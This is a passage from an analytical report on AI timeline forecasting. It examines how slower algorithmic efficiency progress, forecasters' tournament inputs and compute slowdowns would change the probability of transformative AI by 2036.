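| Ceiling | G = r t until G reaches M | r = 0.45, M = 3 OOM | 2.3 OOM | 3.0 OOM |
| Rate tied to compute | G = q × growth in compute, in OOM | q = 0.69; compute growth falls evenly from 0.65 to 0.19 OOM a year over five years, then stays there | 1.5 OOM | 2.1 OOM |

A lower constant rate is appropriate if the usual estimates are too high and the rate is not about to change. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold efficiency gain to methods that developers share, while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. If both figures cover the same period, shared algorithms improved about a quarter as fast as compute in OOM, or about 0.15 OOM a year when compute grows at 0.65. But developers' private methods also produced differences of up to 61-fold in the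 compute needed for a given capability, so a forecast of the first transformative system has to include the private methods of whichever company builds it.

The usual rate could also be too high because some gains don't last. A data filter may help this year's models but be useless for larger ones that need more text. A post-training method may raise scores on a benchmark that no longer matters three years later. Multiplying such gains over a decade overstates the total, because a future model benefits only from the methods that still apply to it.

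Suppose researchers measure 0.45 OOM of progress every year, of which 0.15 is permanent and 0.30 stops applying after three years. At any time, 0.90 OOM of temporary gains are in use, and old ones expire as fast as new ones arrive. Only the permanent part accumulates, so the ten-year gain is 1.5 OOM instead of 4.5.

Nobody has measured how much of the total is temporary. The transformer still helps many years after its invention. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites a hundredfold efficiency gain over three years in matching GPT-2. Gains can therefore compound for at least a few years. The same paper notes that Epoch found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

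In exponential decay, the rate after t years is r e^(−d t), where r is the initial rate and d is the decay constant. All future gains add up to r/d. With an initial rate of 0.45 OOM per year and a decay constant of 0.1, the rate halves about every seven years and the total never exceeds 4.5 OOM. Under the production equation with constant input, the growth rate also falls, but by a smaller percentage each year, and the total has no limit.

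Forethought assumes that the returns to research fall by a fixed amount for each OOM of progress, until they reach zero at a final limit. Its reason is that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and AI may become more like other fields as it matures. If research input grows steadily, the rate of progress is roughly proportional to the returns, so it also falls by a roughly fixed amount per OOM. The rate therefore decays exponentially over time, with d equal to today's rate divided by the number of OOM remaining before the limit.

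With 10 OOM remaining and a rate of 0.45 OOM per year, d is 0.045, so the rate takes 15 years to halve and the ten-year gain is 3.6 OOM. A much faster decay would require either a nearer limit or a slowdown in research input. Forethought guessed that returns fall in a straight line, and no data on AI confirm this.

The case for a ceiling is that no algorithm can train a capable system with almost no computation. Forethought estimates that software could improve by another 6 to 16 OOM after AI systems can fully automate AI research. The estimate begins with human learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP from birth to adulthood. If the first such system takes 10^28 FLOP to train, algorithms could improve by about 4 OOM before matching human efficiency, with a range of 2 to 6. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 OOM for ways to surpass the brain, such as better teaching material and learning rules that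 biology can't use, but calls this part guesswork.

Even the bottom of that range exceeds the 4.5 OOM that the eight-month rate would add in a decade. A ceiling on algorithms as a whole is therefore unlikely to affect a forecast for the mid-2030s, unless the ceiling is close to the lowest values in Epoch's Direct Approach model.

Limits on particular components, such as how fully software uses a chip, could matter sooner. Cunningham and colleagues also consider training that requires two processes whose costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost, making one almost free only doubles overall efficiency, and further gains have to come from the other. With fast progress on the easier process, overall efficiency would rise quickly and then stall. Researchers would then have a strong incentive to switch to the harder process, which might or might not have as much room for improvement.

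A rate tied to compute has the most direct support of the four forms, both from the scale experiments and from the size of the experiments behind new methods. Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms adds that larger experiments can make some good ideas easier to recognise, because the ideas' advantage over a well-tuned older method is bigger at that scale. A compute-tied rate is also the only one of the four that a forecaster has to change whenever the compute projection changes. Treating the algorithmic rate and compute growth as independent would make the forecast too optimistic if compute growth slows, and too pessimistic if it speeds up.

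Growing research input can offset the difficulty of finding new ideas in any of these cases except a hard ceiling or algorithms that already exist but need larger training runs. Past progress stayed fast because companies kept adding researchers and chips. AI systems could now supply much of the extra labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

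AI labour may not be a good substitute for compute, however. On the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found cheap improvements quickly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Suppose compute has two-thirds of the weight in research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and its growth falls to 0.19 OOM a year. In the worked case, the effective research workforce, human and AI together, would then have to grow about 20-fold every year to keep algorithmic progress at 0.45 OOM a year.

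## Model runs with forecasters' slower rates

Economic theory gives reasons to expect slower algorithmic progress, but no probability of a slowdown. Forecasters gave numerical forecasts on this question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent forecasting records, and 89 experts on existential risks such as AI and nuclear war. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. FRI's researchers later substituted some of these forecasts for the original assumptions in Epoch's and Cotra's models.

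### The efficiency question

In one question, participants forecast how much more efficient the training of ImageNet classifiers would be than AlexNet's by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. They started from the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had measured up to 2019. One team extended that trend and got a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030, or about 0.23 OOM a year. Forecasts that extended the trend were above the median, and the median forecasters expected progress to slow.

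In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) calculated the yearly rates implied by the growth between the two dates. The range was 0.09 to 0.2 OOM a year for superforecasters (a halving time of 18 to 40 months) and 0.15 to 0.23 for experts (16 to 24 months). Epoch's Direct Approach model used 0.21 to 0.65 at the time. Just over 30 superforecasters and fewer than 20 experts answered, and only five to seven of the experts specialised in AI.

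The low end of each range is the growth from the group's 5th-percentile forecast for 2024 to its 5th-percentile forecast for 2030, and the high end uses the 95th percentiles. The ranges are therefore not true intervals for the growth rate, because someone unsure how efficient training would be in 2024 could still be confident about the growth after that. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or 0.19 OOM a year, which is close to the top of their range.

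Most of the gap between the forecasters' 0.19 and the middle of Epoch's range, 0.43, comes from the different evidence they started with. Erdil and Besiroglu published their faster estimate in December 2022, after the tournament had closed. The forecasters started from Hernandez and Brown's 0.23 and lowered it only to 0.19 because they expected a slowdown.

Hadshar also collected the teams' reasons. Some thought that researchers might stop working on the problem. OpenAI had set up a public repository, *AI and Efficiency*, to track the most efficient methods, and one team noticed that nobody seemed to have submitted an entry. Another suggested that image classifiers would soon be good enough that improving them further wouldn't be worth the effort. Leading researchers were concentrating on very large models, and users might care more about accuracy than efficiency. Learning to classify images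 might also require some minimum amount of computation. Several forecasters doubted that anyone could repeat a 44-fold gain.

Teams that expected fast progress mostly extended the trend. They also argued that the technology was young and that efficiency would become more valuable as developers ran short of compute. One team pointed to newer ImageNet models that seemed to use far fewer operations than EfficientNet, the most efficient model in OpenAI's records.

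Several of the reasons for slow progress apply only to image classifiers. A company that spends heavily on training a language model still wants to cut that cost, however easy ImageNet has become. The doubt that a large gain can be repeated applies to any kind of model, but we can't tell from it how much slower progress should be.

The end of 2024 has passed, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives no result for the efficiency question. It summarizes the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are known. The forecasters did underestimate AI capabilities. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and AI experts gave 24.6%. This is only indirect evidence about efficiency, since larger training runs also raise benchmark scores.

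Across the resolved questions in the summary, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that the group medians beat it either. This is a modest reason to prefer a measured rate to one that forecasters have lowered by judgment, at least over two or three years, and a weaker reason to extend the measured rate over a decade.

### Epoch's model with the forecasters' inputs

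Hadshar replaced three inputs in the Direct Approach model and kept the rest, including the compute requirement. Because the model draws random values, each result is an average of five runs.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
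| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The defaults date from August 2023, before Epoch revised its spending growth assumption that October. Another table in Hadshar's post lists an older Epoch range for algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75, so it isn't certain which range produced the default results.

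The superforecasters' inputs delay the median by 29 years and the experts' by 16. Both runs also changed spending, so neither isolates the effect of the algorithmic rate. Hadshar also tested the inputs one at a time, but reports only their order of importance in the post. Slower growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress, and the starting level of spending made very little.

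The two main causes of the delay, slower algorithmic progress and slower spending growth, each add more time when the other is present, so the delay can't be divided neatly between them. A rough calculation can illustrate this using the midpoint of each range. It reduces the algorithmic rates by a third, as Epoch's median transfer factor does, and assumes that chips improve by 0.1 OOM per dollar each year, a trend cited in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar's personal assessment of the forecasts. With Epoch's rates, closing a 6 OOM gap takes about 10 years. Using the superforecasters' algorithmic rate alone adds 5 years, using their spending growth alone adds 4, and using both adds 16.

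The spending forecasts behind these results were badly wrong. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, before the superforecasters settled on $35 million for 2024. With the same improvement in chips, the spending growth they forecast would increase the compute of the largest run about 1.4-fold a year, whereas developers of frontier language models have increased it about fivefold a year since 2020. When physical compute grows that quickly, the same cut in the algorithmic rate delays transformative AI by less than two years. The medians of 2065 and 2052 therefore greatly overstate the delay that slower algorithmic progress alone would cause.

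### Cotra's model with the same forecasts

A month earlier, Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, had put the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time from algorithmic progress | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
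| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Probability of enough compute by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters' algorithmic rate is slower than Epoch's but faster than Cotra's, so in this run it brings the date forward. The 40-year delay comes entirely from spending and hardware. Part of the hardware difference arose because the question's wording led forecasters to predict retail prices, while Cotra had allowed for large companies' discounts and for chips designed for machine learning.

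Hadshar then changed only the algorithmic rate. Cotra had lengthened the measured halving times by a factor that Hadshar estimated at about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' halving time lengthens it from 1.6 to 2.72 years, which lowers the rate from 0.19 to 0.11 OOM a year. This slower rate did not significantly change the model's probabilities.

Cotra's ceilings probably explain much of that result. Between 2025 and 2050, the faster rate would add 4.7 OOM and the slower one 2.8. But Cotra's model caps the total gain at 2 or 3 OOM for four of the six anchors, which removes most of the difference between the rates. The ceilings have less effect on a forecast for 2035. By then the two rates would have added 1.9 and 1.1 OOM, and most of the 0.8 OOM difference would remain.

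In a personal assessment, Hadshar agrees with the superforecasters on algorithmic progress and mostly with Cotra on spending and hardware. Hadshar shortens Cotra's halving times by 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years, partly because of Erdil and Besiroglu's results. With Hadshar's preferred values for all the inputs, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 rises from 46% to 53%. That run doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithmic rate either, because it also lowers the starting level of spending and slows its growth.

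### Doubts the inputs don't capture

After the tournament, FRI asked participants directly about transformative AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Epoch's model with superforecasters' inputs gives 53%. For experts, the figures are 16% and 65%. Using only the forecasts of participants who answered the survey changes the model's results by about one percentage point, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different people.

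(The text of Hadshar's post also gives model results of 35% and 46% for 2070, which conflict with its tables. The 35% is the superforecasters' result from Cotra's model, so it was probably copied across by mistake.)

Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%. The superforecasters' own forecast is another 49 percentage points lower. The inputs therefore account for about a third of the disagreement, and the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for only part of that third. For the experts, the inputs account for less than a fifth of the disagreement.

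Some of the remaining gap comes from definitions. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year rose more than 15% above its previous record. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has comparably profound effects. Many of them evidently thought such AI might exist without producing 15% growth, but 13% is still far below 53%.

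The forecasters probably also disagreed with the models about how much compute transformative AI needs, or whether compute is enough. The tournament had no question on this, and Hadshar thinks it unlikely that participants would have accepted the Direct Approach model's assumptions. In a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the compute requirement matters far more than the inputs FRI had studied. He got a median of about 2030 by using requirements he found reasonable and keeping all of Cotra's other assumptions. Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters most but replied that the other inputs are important for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, since they move the median from 2050 to 2090.

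The survey answers are also too inconsistent to treat 3.75% as a precise estimate. The chance that growth exceeds 15% at any time before 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it does so by 2070, but superforecasters gave 3% for 2100 and 3.75% for 2070. Experts gave 10% for 2100 and 16% for 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that elsewhere in the tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. Their probabilities seem to depend heavily on how the question describes the technology.

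### Slower research in the AI Futures Model

In both substitution exercises, the user can set the algorithmic rate directly. In the AI Futures Model, the rate depends on research effort, so forecasters can slow it by assuming slower growth in compute or staff.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues compared the December 2025 version with the simpler model behind *AI 2027* in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. With median settings, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which would do the work of many copies of a company's best programmers at 30 times their speed, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They traced the five years to four changes:

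| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce | About 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments, as well as labour, as a research input | About 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI systems that help with research | About 2 years |
| Other parameter updates, mostly about the length of tasks AI can complete | About 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from diminishing returns. In the older model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast indefinitely, but in the newer one the benefit fades. The rest comes from lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, and the group doesn't separate the two effects. The first change in the table doesn't isolate the algorithmic rate either, because a company with less compute also trains smaller models.

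Updating Davidson's 2023 model instead makes its forecast earlier. With his original settings, it predicted general AI in about 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This run, too, changes both the compute and algorithm inputs.

A more drastic experiment with an unreleased version of the AI Futures Model stops the growth of compute for both training and experiments. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder normally arrives in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, and the wait after the freeze grows from about three years to about twelve. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year late. The delay is shorter because most of the necessary progress has already happened by 2029, and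 research effort stays high even though it grows more slowly.

With the earlier stop, progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. Growth in training compute normally supplies roughly half of progress, and all of that disappears. Algorithms supply the other half and improve at about half their normal rate, averaged over the twelve years. Compute for experiments accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so without that contribution, algorithmic progress gradually declines towards 30% of its normal rate.

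These figures give a rough estimate of the delay from the algorithmic slowdown alone. If training compute kept growing and algorithms improved at half their normal rate, overall progress would run at three-quarters of its normal speed, and the three-year wait would become four years. The actual delay would be less than a year, because algorithms would still improve at well above half their normal rate during the first few years. This estimate ignores changes in how much AI systems speed up research, and it concerns the automation of coding, which would come well before transformative AI.

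## A worked calculation of the probability by 2036

Most published reruns changed spending, hardware or other inputs along with the algorithmic rate. The calculation below changes only the algorithmic rate and runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036. Its inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

The probability of having enough compute for transformative AI by 2036 is the probability that the compute gap is smaller than ten years' growth in effective compute.

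### Ten years of physical compute

Suppose the compute of the largest training run grows by 0.65 OOM (4.5-fold) a year for four years, then by 0.19 OOM (1.55-fold) a year for six. The total growth is 4 × 0.65 + 6 × 0.19, or about 3.75 OOM if the yearly rates are not rounded. Lifland used the same two rates but moved gradually from one to the other.

Several constraints make a slowdown around 2030 plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they reach about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would then require more than doubling the industry's yearly investment, from perhaps $1 trillion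 in 2027.

Construction also takes longer at larger scales. Companies can rent thousands of chips almost immediately, but a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. This would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Developers can put off the effect on their largest training runs for a year or two by giving those runs a bigger share of their chips.

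Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027.

The later rate of 0.19 OOM a year is close to what developers would get from better chips alone, since performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 OOM a year since 2023. That rate may be too low, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing by 0.40 OOM a year, by Epoch AI's count. The total would be 1.2 OOM higher if training compute grew by 0.40 OOM a year for the last six years of the forecast, and 0.9 OOM lower if the slowdown came two years earlier.

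### Ten years of algorithmic progress

In ten years, algorithms add 4.5 OOM with an eight-month halving time and 2.3 OOM with a 16-month one.

For a decaying rate, suppose progress starts at 0.45 OOM a year and the rate halves every five years. The decay constant d is ln 2 / 5, or 0.139, and the gain over ten years is

(0.45 / 0.139) × (1 − e^(−0.139 × 10)) = 2.4 OOM

If algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to compute at the earlier ratio of 0.69, it gains 0.69 × 3.75, or about 2.6 OOM, over ten years. This somewhat understates the gain because it leaves out the lag before research adjusts.

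### From growth to probability

A simple assumption is that the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 OOM. With the eight-month halving time, effective compute grows by 3.75 + 4.52 = 8.27 OOM, so the probability under this assumption is 8.27 / 12, or 69%.

The second belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 8 OOM and a standard deviation of 4, cut off at zero because a negative gap would mean an existing training run was already large enough. A total of 8.27 OOM is 0.07 standard deviations above the mean, and 52.7% of the full normal distribution lies below that point. Removing the 2.3% below zero and rescaling the rest gives (52.7 − 2.3) / (100 − 2.3), or 52%.

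| Algorithmic progress | OOM from algorithms | Total OOM by end of 2036 | Probability, even spread | Probability, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-month halving time | 4.52 | 8.27 | 69% | 52% |
| Tied to compute growth | 2.60 | 6.35 | 53% | 32% |
| 8-month rate that itself halves every five years | 2.44 | 6.19 | 52% | 31% |
| 16-month halving time | 2.26 | 6.01 | 50% | 29% |
| None | 0 | 3.75 | 31% | 12% |

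The probability by 2036 is almost the same under all three kinds of slower progress. A forecaster who is sure that progress will slow, but not how, would lower the probability by about 16 to 19 percentage points with the even spread and 19 to 22 with the normal distribution.

The uncertainty in the measured rate affects the probability more than the choice between the even spread and the normal distribution does. Across Ho and colleagues' 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, the probability falls from 91% to 53% with the even spread, and from 77% to 32% with the normal distribution.

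### The density rule

The table follows a general rule:

loss of probability ≈ density of the gap distribution × OOM lost

The density is the probability the forecaster gives to each OOM in the range that effective compute would no longer cover. With the even spread, the density is 100 / 12, or 8.3 percentage points per OOM. Lengthening the halving time from 8 to 16 months reduces effective compute by 2.26 OOM, which lowers the probability by 19 points. The normal distribution is denser in this range, at about 10 points per OOM, so the same change lowers the probability by 22 points.

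The rule also implies that the algorithmic rate hardly matters for some forecasters. Someone whose gap distribution has a mean of 3 OOM and a standard deviation of 1 is almost certain that compute will suffice by 2036 at either rate. Someone confident that the gap exceeds 15 OOM is confident that compute will not suffice by then, again at either rate.

Forecasters can also use the rule when the rate is uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, criticised Cotra's model for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a distribution. If probability is spread evenly over the 12 OOM, the choice makes no difference as long as effective compute stays within that range, because only the average gain matters. A 16-month halving time plus a 50% chance of one sudden 2 OOM improvement gives the same probability, 58%, as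 a steady rate that adds one more OOM.

Uncertainty about the rate does raise the probability when the forecaster thinks a small gap is unlikely. Suppose the gap has a mean of 13.4 OOM and a standard deviation of 4, so that the eight-month rate gives a probability of 10%. If the true rate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times that rate, the probability is 3% or 24%, which averages to more than 13%. The average rate hasn't changed, but the fast case adds more probability than the slow case removes. Rare, large advances such as the transformer would have this effect.

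### When the slowdown begins to matter

A decaying rate of algorithmic progress lowers the probability less in the early years because progress starts at the full rate. By the end of 2031, physical compute has grown by 2.80 OOM in this calculation. Algorithms have added 2.26 OOM at the full rate, 1.63 with decay and 1.13 at half the rate. With the even spread, the corresponding probabilities are 42%, 37% and 33%.

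Decay has cost 5 points by then, compared with 9 points for the lower constant rate. By 2036 the two have nearly converged, and after mid-2038 the decaying rate has produced the smaller total gain. The time needed to close a particular gap shows the same pattern:

| Compute gap at end of 2026 | 8-month halving time | 8-month rate that halves every five years | 16-month halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
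| 3 OOM | 2.7 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 OOM | 6.5 years | 9.4 years | 10.0 years |
| 8 OOM | 9.6 years | 16.9 years | 14.8 years |

The decay has little effect on the forecast date for a 3 OOM gap, but it delays the date by seven years for an 8 OOM gap. If the rate of progress instead halved immediately and then stayed constant, the delay for the 8 OOM gap would be shorter.

These delays are much longer than the 1.4 years that halving the algorithmic rate added to a 6 OOM gap in the first example, where physical compute never slowed. Algorithms supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute while physical compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year, but 70% once that growth falls to 0.19 OOM. If physical compute grew at that lower rate from the start, closing a 6 OOM gap would take 6 / (0.19 + 0.45), or 9.4 years, with an eight-month halving time and 14.4 years with a 16-month one, so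 halving the algorithmic rate would add five years.

The probability for a fixed year behaves differently from the median date. With the even spread, halving the algorithmic rate lowers the 2036 probability by 19 percentage points whether or not compute slows, because it removes the same 2.26 OOM. A model's median date can therefore look very sensitive to the algorithmic rate while its probability for 2036 does not.

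If algorithmic progress is tied to compute, a compute slowdown lowers the probability by almost twice as much as it otherwise would. At 0.65 OOM per year, physical compute would have grown by about 6.5 OOM in ten years, so the assumed slowdown removes 2.8 OOM. This lowers the probability by 23 percentage points if algorithms keep improving at the eight-month rate. If they slow down with compute, the total loss is 4.7 OOM of effective compute, which lowers the probability by 39 points.

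Whitfill and colleagues, who proposed the proportional link, also found weak evidence that each additional OOM of effective compute lengthens the tasks AI can complete by less than the one before. When they allowed for this, they estimated that a compute slowdown would delay AI systems that can complete week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. If they are right, forecasters who extrapolate the gap from recent capability gains will underestimate it.

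### A requirement stated in older algorithms

So far the calculation has used the same gap for every rate of algorithmic progress, which is correct if the forecaster estimates the gap directly for the end of 2026. Many published estimates instead state the compute requirement in terms of older algorithms. The rate then enters the calculation twice, first to update the requirement to the end of 2026 and then to project later progress.

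In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo asked whether developers with the ideas of 2020 could have built transformative AI if computers had been a trillion times faster. They would have had 10^35 FLOP to train a model, compared with about 10^23 for models such as GPT-3. He put the probability at 90% and noted that Cotra's distribution implied about 50%.

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. Six years of progress at the eight-month rate lower a requirement of 10^35 FLOP by 2.7 OOM, to 10^32.3, leaving a gap of 5.6 OOM above Grok 4's compute. At a 16-month rate, the requirement falls by only 1.4 OOM and the gap is 6.9 OOM.

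On the compute path used here, developers reach Kokotajlo's mark in late 2032 at the eight-month rate and in early 2039 at the 16-month rate. If the gap were 5.6 OOM in both cases, the slower rate would delay the date only until the end of 2035. Someone who uses a requirement from 2020 and changes only the future rate will therefore miss about half of the delay.

The starting point is uncertain too, because companies no longer disclose the compute of most large models. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has enough chips in 2026 to pre-train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Starting from a run of that size would reduce either gap by 0.9 OOM.

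### What a probability below 10% requires

Even without algorithmic progress, physical compute gives a probability of 12% with the normal gap distribution and 31% with the even spread. A forecaster who puts the probability below 10% therefore has to believe that the gap is larger or that more compute would not be enough.

The next table shows how much each belief must change for the probability to fall to 10%. The second column keeps an even spread 12 OOM wide but moves it upwards, which rules out gaps smaller than the stated minimum. The third moves the mean of the normal distribution and keeps its standard deviation at 4. The last keeps the original even spread and adds a chance that no attainable amount of compute would be enough.

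| Algorithmic progress | Smallest possible gap, even spread | Mean gap, normal distribution | Chance that compute is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-month halving time | 7.1 OOM | 13.4 OOM | 85% |
| 16-month halving time | 4.8 OOM | 11.1 OOM | 80% |
| None | 2.6 OOM | 8.6 OOM | 68% |

A mean gap of 13.4 OOM above Grok 4 implies that training transformative AI would take about 10^40 FLOP with today's algorithms, roughly one OOM less than Cotra's evolution anchor of about 10^41 FLOP. To get a probability below 10% this way at the eight-month rate, a forecaster has to think that training transformative AI probably takes nearly as much computation as evolution did, even after the progress of the past six years.

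Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* considers a distribution over the computation needed to develop AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The distribution spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10^21 FLOP to 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of the computation evolution performed. Each order of magnitude therefore gets 4 percentage points, and the remaining 20% covers requirements above the range. The lower end is enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, which Davidson took as the least that developers would need for debugging.

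Counting only growth in physical compute, he used this distribution to estimate a 15% probability by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 29% if it reached $100 billion. Training runs have since covered 5.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude (OOM) without producing such a system. Removing those 5.7 OOM and rescaling raises the probability for each remaining OOM from 4 percentage points to 4 / 0.77, or 5.2. With the growth assumed here, the probability by 2036 is 43% with algorithmic progress at the eight-month rate, 31% at half that rate and 19% with no algorithmic progress. These figures generously treat 10^41 FLOP as the upper end with today's algorithms.

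At the eight-month rate, a probability below 10% requires an average of no more than 1.2 percentage points for each of the next 8.3 OOM, less than a quarter of the density in the updated distribution. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that 12 OOM would very likely be enough. Someone who gives 90% to a gap below 12 OOM and only 10% to a gap below 8.3 OOM has to put the other 80 points into the 3.7 OOM in between, or more than 21 points per OOM. They would need a specific reason to expect the requirement to fall in such a narrow band.

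A forecaster might reasonably concentrate probability around 10 OOM above today's largest run if the only method that seems certain to work is an enormous search requiring that much compute. But an argument that a trillion times more compute would be enough is little help in judging whether a million times more would be. The forecaster still has to consider methods that need less compute, including ones nobody has thought of.

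Davidson's own overall estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, was below 10% for a different reason. He gave only 30% of the weight to compute-based estimates, with 30% on estimates based on years of research, 30% on estimates based on the amount of research, and 10% on the milestone being impossible. The compute-based estimates alone gave 15%, while those based on years of research gave about 4%.

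His method also deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems had come to the goal, and its record of failed attempts stopped in 2020. The 8% is therefore a starting point to update with later evidence, and it offers little support for a figure below 10% now.

### Whether compute is what is missing

The most direct way to reject the calculation is to deny that more effective compute would produce transformative AI. In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this argument about Kokotajlo's proposal to simulate a scanned human brain and search for variations that work.

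Shah applied the proposal to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about $3 of computing. As far as Shah knew, researchers had not produced a simulation as impressive as a worm, so evidently compute was not the obstacle. Shah suspected that too much was unspecified, such as how to connect the neurons and feed them information, and that searching through the possibilities would quickly exhaust any budget.

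Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, while a human brain has to rely on general patterns. Shah pointed out that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300.

The example is strong evidence against that one proposal but much weaker evidence against scaling up language models, which developers already know how to train and which have improved with compute over many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's other proposals included a much larger language model that calls on copies of itself, and a larger version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on thousands of games. A sceptic has to explain why all of these would fail.

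Kokotajlo later suggested one possible explanation, which is that the scaling laws might stop holding, as they arguably did for LSTMs. He put the chance of this happening within 6 orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%. He thought it would probably prevent the larger language model from working, but not necessarily the methods that search for new designs.

The calculation can include this doubt. If w is the probability that compute is what is missing, and p is the probability that something else produces transformative AI by 2036 when it isn't, then

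P = w × P(gap closes) + (1 − w) × p

If w is 50% and p is zero, the probability with the even spread is 34% at the eight-month rate and 25% at the 16-month rate. Halving the algorithmic rate lowers the probability by 9 points instead of 19, because the rate has no effect in the half of cases where compute is the wrong thing to measure.

But setting p to zero is a strong assumption. Even if w is only 10%, the eight-month rate contributes 7 percentage points, and the total stays below 10% only if p is less than about 3.5%. Choosing a p that low would mean confidently predicting that researchers won't find whatever is missing within a decade.

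Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, criticised Cotra's model on similar grounds in 2021. He expected a new paradigm that effective compute wouldn't capture, and thought researchers would probably find one before the 2050s if deep learning took that long to pay off. Astral Codex Ten notes that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026, and that effective compute has mostly worked as a measure of progress since 2020. This makes a low value of w harder to defend than it was in 2021, although several of the remaining OOM are beyond anything developers have tried.

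The calculation also assumes that once there is enough compute, developers train the system and companies adopt it immediately. If this takes two years instead, the gap has to close by the end of 2034. With the even spread, the probability then falls from 69% to 58% at the eight-month rate and from 50% to 43% at the 16-month rate. The 11-point drop at the eight-month rate is over half the 19-point drop from halving the rate of algorithmic progress.
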